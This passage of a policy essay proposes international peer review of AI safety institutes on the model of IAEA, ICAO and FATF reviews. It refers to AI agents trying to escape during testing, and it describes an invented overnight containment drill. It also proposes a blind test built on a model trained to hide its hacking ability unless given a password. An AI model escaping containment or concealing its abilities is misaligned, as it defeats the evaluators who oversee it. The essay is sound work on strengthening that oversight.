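Peer reviewers could assess AI safety institutes against ISO/IEC 17025, the existing international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, such as those that analyse drinking water. It requires a laboratory to protect its impartiality, show that its methods suit their purpose, estimate the uncertainty of its results and keep records that would let someone repeat the test. Most AI safety institutes resemble such a laboratory more than they resemble the NNSA. Together with the guidance on evaluation that the network completed in July 2026, the standard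 would give a first mission a sufficient basis for reviewing measurement.

It would give reviewers little guidance on containment, because it wasn't written for AI models that try to escape during testing. That is a serious gap after the events of July 2026, and the standards that the 400 scientists want would help to fill it. In the meantime, a host and its reviewers could agree on a page or two of their own containment standards. Findings based on those would depend more on the reviewers' judgement than IRRS findings do, so an unwilling host could dismiss them more easily.

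The nuclear reviews also had a head start because the IAEA had already revised its code on reactor design by 1988, twelve years before China's first mission. AI safety institutes don't have to wait that long, but their first few missions would probably improve the standards as much as they improve the host institute.

### Testers without powers

Licensing, inspection and enforcement are central to an IRRS mission, and most AI safety institutes do none of them. Reviewers can leave out the modules on those functions and still examine an institute's mandate, staff, methods, security and freedom to report its findings.

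A harder version of the objection is that peer review could improve an AI safety institute that has little influence over what developers do. A better nuclear regulator makes reactors safer because it can stop an operator from running one, whereas a developer may ignore an AI institute's report even if it is excellent.

This is partly right, but institutes already affect models without formal powers. AISI finds vulnerabilities, and developers credit it for them in their own reports. An institute that tests badly can also do harm by giving a government false reassurance or by allowing an agent uncontrolled access to the internet. That is enough reason to check an institute's work, but it doesn't justify telling the public that a good review of the institute means AI is well controlled.

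An IRRS team can also address recommendations to the government rather than the regulator. Reviewers of an AI institute could, in theory, recommend that the government give it a legal right to test models before release. They would have trouble justifying this recommendation, because no agreed text requires countries to have such a law, and the United States would be unlikely to approve a text that did. The reviewers could still record, for example, that a developer had refused access three times in a year, and a parliament could use that record when considering such a law.

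### Years between visits, weeks between models

Belfield expected in September 2024 that government evaluations would begin in earnest with GPT-5, Gemini 2, Claude 4 and Llama 4. By October 2026 AISI was testing Gemini 4. If a government had requested a review when Belfield was writing, with the two to three years' notice that the IAEA normally asks for, the reviewers would have arrived in late 2026 at the earliest. By then, the models that the host had used to begin its self-assessment would no longer have been considered frontier AI.

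An institute's budget, reporting lines and record-keeping change more slowly than models do, so a mission's findings on them should stay current for longer. A favourable finding on containment could go out of date within months, even if nothing at the institute changed. AISI's decision to allow internet access seemed acceptable with earlier models, but it became dangerous because the models improved while the institute's procedure stayed the same.

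A faster cycle than the IAEA's would help. Institutes are small and have far fewer laws and facilities to examine than a nuclear regulator, so six months' notice should be enough. A follow-up could come after nine months instead of two to four years. Reviewers could also write findings that expire, for example by approving an arrangement only for models up to a stated level of ability. And institutes could copy the EU's nuclear rule that a serious accident triggers an extra review.

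No schedule of visits would catch sudden changes. Brundage suggests that some important changes in AI might take hours, minutes or even seconds, whereas the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a weapon. That speed is a problem if inspectors are meant to detect violations in time, but a peer review has the more modest purpose of finding out whether an institute would notice such a change itself and who would be told.

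### Secrets

An institute's secrets include models, test questions and results. The models belong to companies, which may have supplied them without safeguards. The test questions lose their value if a developer can train a model on them, and the results can show an attacker which methods work. Leaving all of this out of a review would remove most of what is new. Experts convened by Oxford's Martin School and the Carnegie Endowment faced the same difficulty when they discussed scientific assessments of AI, because insisting on peer-reviewed research rules out the most current information, which companies hold (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

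The nuclear security reviews suggest a partial solution to the problem of sharing sensitive information. China let an employee of an American weapons laboratory study how it guarded a power plant, on the understanding that the details would stay confidential. AI safety institutes could similarly show reviewers test material on their own premises without letting them take copies, and put sensitive findings in an annex that only the host receives.

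Reviewers could also learn a lot without access to the models. To understand the July incident, they would want to know who approved the internet connection, what instructions the agents received, and when the first alert appeared, all of which AISI can answer from its own records. Reviewers could also watch the staff test a model that anyone can download, which would not require a company's permission. This would test the staff's methods well but reveal little about how they handle the most dangerous models, which is where AISI's arrangements failed.

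Secrecy is a bigger obstacle in the United States, where the government has ordered a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. If the most important tests move into that process, a review of the unclassified centre would cover less of the country's testing. The reviewers could say so in their report but could do little else about it.

### Rivals

Regulators share nuclear safety knowledge fairly freely because it has little military value, and because an accident in one country can turn voters against reactors in another. The second reason also applies to AI, since a disaster caused by one company would hurt companies everywhere. But a good test of whether a model can break into a network also shows how to get a model to do it, so a reviewer from a rival country would learn something that country's military could use.

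In October 2026, the Trump administration lifted its hold on AISI's access to new models after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who partly credited a recent summit with King Charles for making the necessary conversations possible. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. If even an ally has to lobby for access and can't be sure of keeping it, Chinese reviewers are unlikely to visit the American centre soon.

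Peer review missions might start with a narrower subject, such as incident response. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* recommends that the United States and China work together on process standards that build mutual trust, such as plans for incident response and recovery. The two governments agreed in 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, which gives them something specific to review. Each side could let the other's experts watch a drill without giving them access to a model. The experts could find out who answers at night, how quickly that person can reach a developer, and whether the two sides mean the same thing by "incident".

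Chinese and Western experts have written about AI safety together. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the work on the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), with contributors from Chinese technology companies, European universities and a Russian institute. But the paper proposes a framework centred on the United Nations and criticises countries that seek strategic advantage through export controls. That criticism applies mainly to the United States, whether or not the paper names it.

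Reviews should also stay separate from the supply of chips. Belfield uses access to chips as an incentive to join, which would be powerful. But a government that could lose access to chips over a bad report would prepare its self-assessment with lawyers, and the review would lose the candour that makes it useful.

### Who would organise the reviews

The IAEA supports its missions with permanent staff, guidelines, software and decades of experience. The network of AI institutes has a coordinator, Britain. According to LBC, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain to act as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards on frontier AI, and to make this the main focus of its G20 presidency. Britain's AISI is the best-funded institute of its kind and could spare staff for missions. But it needs outside review as much as the others do, and it depends on American companies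 for access to models. It shouldn't choose its own reviewers, or soften a report on the American centre for fear of losing that access.

A UN agency might look more neutral. The obvious candidate, the International Telecommunication Union, already works on AI standards. Critics quoted in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* complain that its loose procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and some major American companies have dropped out. A larger membership would also slow decisions.

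Peer review may not require complete trust, however. *After Guterres at the UN*, an article in the Albanian outlet Albeu, cites unnamed media reports that China has reservations about the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, as a candidate for UN Secretary-General because of his close relations with Washington. If so, this didn't stop China from hosting an IRRS mission in 2025 and a nuclear security review in 2026. A government can distrust the head of an organisation and still find its reviews useful, as long as it has a say in who the reviewers are and what they see.

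The IAEA has also shown how an organiser can earn some credibility by inviting an IRRS mission to review itself. The agency runs laboratories in Vienna, Seibersdorf and Monaco that use radiation, and a regulator on its own staff supervises them. World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* describes a ten-day visit by ten senior experts from ten countries, including the United States, Brazil and Zimbabwe, plus two IAEA staff members and an Austrian observer. Carl-Magnus Larsson led the team. Grossi had requested the mission the year before, which is less notice than the agency recommends to governments.

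The reviewers concluded that the IAEA's programme was well established, but told the agency to review whether its regulator had enough people and money, and to consider formalising the arrangements that kept the regulator independent. The regulator still had to develop an inspection programme and plan, finish and adopt its procedures for authorising work, and arrange regular independent assessments of its own safety culture. China received similar advice on inspection planning and safety culture in 2025.

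This mission may be a better precedent for AI than any of the reviews of China. AISI, like the IAEA, handles hazardous things in its own facilities and checks its own precautions. The IAEA has an internal regulator, and outsiders examine whether that regulator is independent. An AI institute could give one person the authority to stop any evaluation, have that person report directly to the director, and ask foreign reviewers whether the arrangement works in practice. The team that reviewed the IAEA included two IAEA employees, which an AI institute should not copy.

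### What a host could do with a good report

Russian media presented a review of the country's nuclear regulator as praise for the safety of its reactors. Governments and companies would be at least as tempted to present a review of an AI safety institute as praise for the safety of AI models. Reviewers might find that an institute keeps good records. The government might then announce that foreign experts had endorsed the institute, and a company might advertise that the institute had tested its model. None of these statements would mean that the model was safe.

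Defenders of peer review can reply that governments will make such claims anyway, and that a published report at least lets others contradict them. This defence holds only if the full report comes out soon after the press release. The organisers could make publication a condition of the visit, with a confidential annex for security matters, instead of leaving the decision to the host. They could also forbid overall verdicts like "effective and credible", which the 2016 team applied to the NNSA, and list on the first page everything the reviewers did not see.

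Some governments would decline an invitation on these terms. That is probably acceptable for a new scheme, because a few strict reviews would do more for its reputation than many lenient ones. But the most secretive institutes would stay outside, and foreign experts would learn nothing about them. The IAEA has generally chosen wider participation over stricter reviews.

### A mission to an imaginary institute

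The following mission and its host institute are invented for illustration. The institute has 120 staff and no power to license models, which it receives under voluntary agreements with developers.

| | Invented AI mission | Usual IRRS practice |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Six months, with a request in March 2027 | Two to three years |
| Scope | Test methods, containment, independence of findings; no classified work | Ten core modules, plus policy discussions |
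| Benchmark | ISO/IEC 17025, the network's 2026 guidance, and a two-page containment text agreed in advance | IAEA safety standards |
| Self-assessment | 40 questions over three months | Nine months or longer |
| Team | Eight experts from six countries and a coordinator | 12 to 21 experts |
| Visit | 6 to 17 September 2027 | 9 to 15 days |
| Publication | Full report after 60 days, with a confidential security annex | After 90 days, unless the host objects |
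| Follow-up | 5 to 7 June 2028 | Two to four years later |

The team consists of a leader from another institute, two specialists in testing agents, two network security experts, a biologist, a statistician and a nuclear regulator who has served on IRRS missions. Nobody on it has worked in the past two years for the host or for a developer whose models the host tests. This rule excludes many of the best candidates, because the field is small and people move between companies and institutes.

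In its self-assessment, the institute reports that it monitors all evaluations of agents. On the second afternoon, the reviewers watch staff start an overnight evaluation in which a downloadable model has to find its way through a simulated company network. The head of security has agreed to a drill that the staff don't know about. A harmless program inside the test environment tries to contact an outside server that the reviewers control. The firewall blocks it and sends an alert, which nobody reads until nine the next morning, fourteen hours later.

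The institute's answer is true but incomplete, because its software monitored the evaluation but no person was watching the software. The reviewers ask why and learn that managers approved unattended overnight runs two years earlier, when agents rarely got far enough to cause trouble.

The reviewers' finding follows the IRRS format. They record the fourteen-hour delay as the observation and cite the agreed containment text, which requires an institute to be able to stop a run within 30 minutes of an alert. The recommendation reads: "The institute should not run agents overnight unless someone on duty can see the alerts and stop the run." The institute can comply by hiring people for a night shift, paying another agency to watch, or testing only during the day. The reviewers don't accept a draft duty roster as evidence of compliance. At the follow-up in June, they repeat the drill on a night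 of their choosing and close the finding only if somebody stops the run in time.

The team examines independence by asking for every draft of the institute's last five published reports and comparing them with the final versions. In one case, a ministry official had asked for a six-week delay, and the report came out after the developer had released the model. The reviewers suggest that the institute publish the date it finished each test, so that readers can see such delays. They also talk to two developers without the institute's staff present.

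This would reveal more than an organisation chart does, but not a phone call that an official made to the director before anyone had written a draft. Reviewers would have the best chance of learning about the call in a private conversation with an employee who trusted them, and a determined government could keep any such employee out of the review.

The drill goes further than the observations in an ordinary IRRS mission. It is possible because the institute runs the hazardous activity itself and can stop it with little disruption. No sensible nuclear regulator would let visitors stage a surprise drill at a working reactor, but AI institutes can rehearse their accidents easily, and peer reviews of them should include such rehearsals.

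### Audits, ratings and blind tests

Aviation has a stricter system. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how governments supervise their airlines and airports. It began with voluntary and confidential assessments in the 1990s, and its member states made the audits universal and mandatory from 1999. ICAO publishes scores and warns other states if it finds a significant safety concern. After it issued a warning about Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand reformed its aviation authority, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017.

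In aviation, a voluntary audit scheme became compulsory within a few years. But ICAO's auditors apply binding standards under a 1944 treaty, and countries can refuse to let aircraft land if they come from a country that falls short of those standards. An AI safety institute that doesn't license anything faces no comparable penalty.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, is closer to peer review. Officials from member countries rate one another's laws and how well those laws work in practice. The members discuss each report before the FATF publishes it, and they can put a country with serious weaknesses on a public list that banks and investors treat as a warning. The United States and China both take part, while Russia has been suspended since 2023.

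In 2016 the FATF's evaluators gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on who really owns a company. Congress passed a law to address this in January 2021, and its reporting rules took effect in 2024, but the Treasury exempted American companies from them in 2025. Even a published evaluation with ratings can lose its effect when a government changes its policy. Ratings also encourage countries to pass laws mainly to improve their score. AI institutes could still adopt the FATF's separate rating for how well rules work in practice, since the IAEA's teams have sometimes closed findings based on a draft.

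The most promising addition is the proficiency test, which ordinary laboratories use. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories without telling them what it contains, then compares their answers with the true value. The usual score is z = (x − X) / σ, where x is the laboratory's result, X is the true or agreed value, and σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score below −3 or above 3 means that something went wrong.

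For AI, the organiser could train a model to solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks, but to hide most of this ability unless the prompt contains a password. It would then give the model to several institutes without the password and ask them to find out what share of the tasks the model can solve. If σ is 5 percentage points, an institute that uncovers the hidden ability and reports 37% gets a z-score of −0.6, while one that reports 22% gets −3.6, a serious underestimate. The institutes don't have to reveal their methods, and no company has to share a commercial model.

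The network's joint tests already compare institutes' results, but with an ordinary model nobody knows the right answer, so all the institutes could agree and still be wrong. Planting an ability in the model solves this problem but makes the test somewhat less realistic. An institute might become very good at finding passwords that other researchers have hidden and still miss an ability that arose during normal training. The test also can't show whether the institute would be allowed to publish what it found, which a visiting team might learn.
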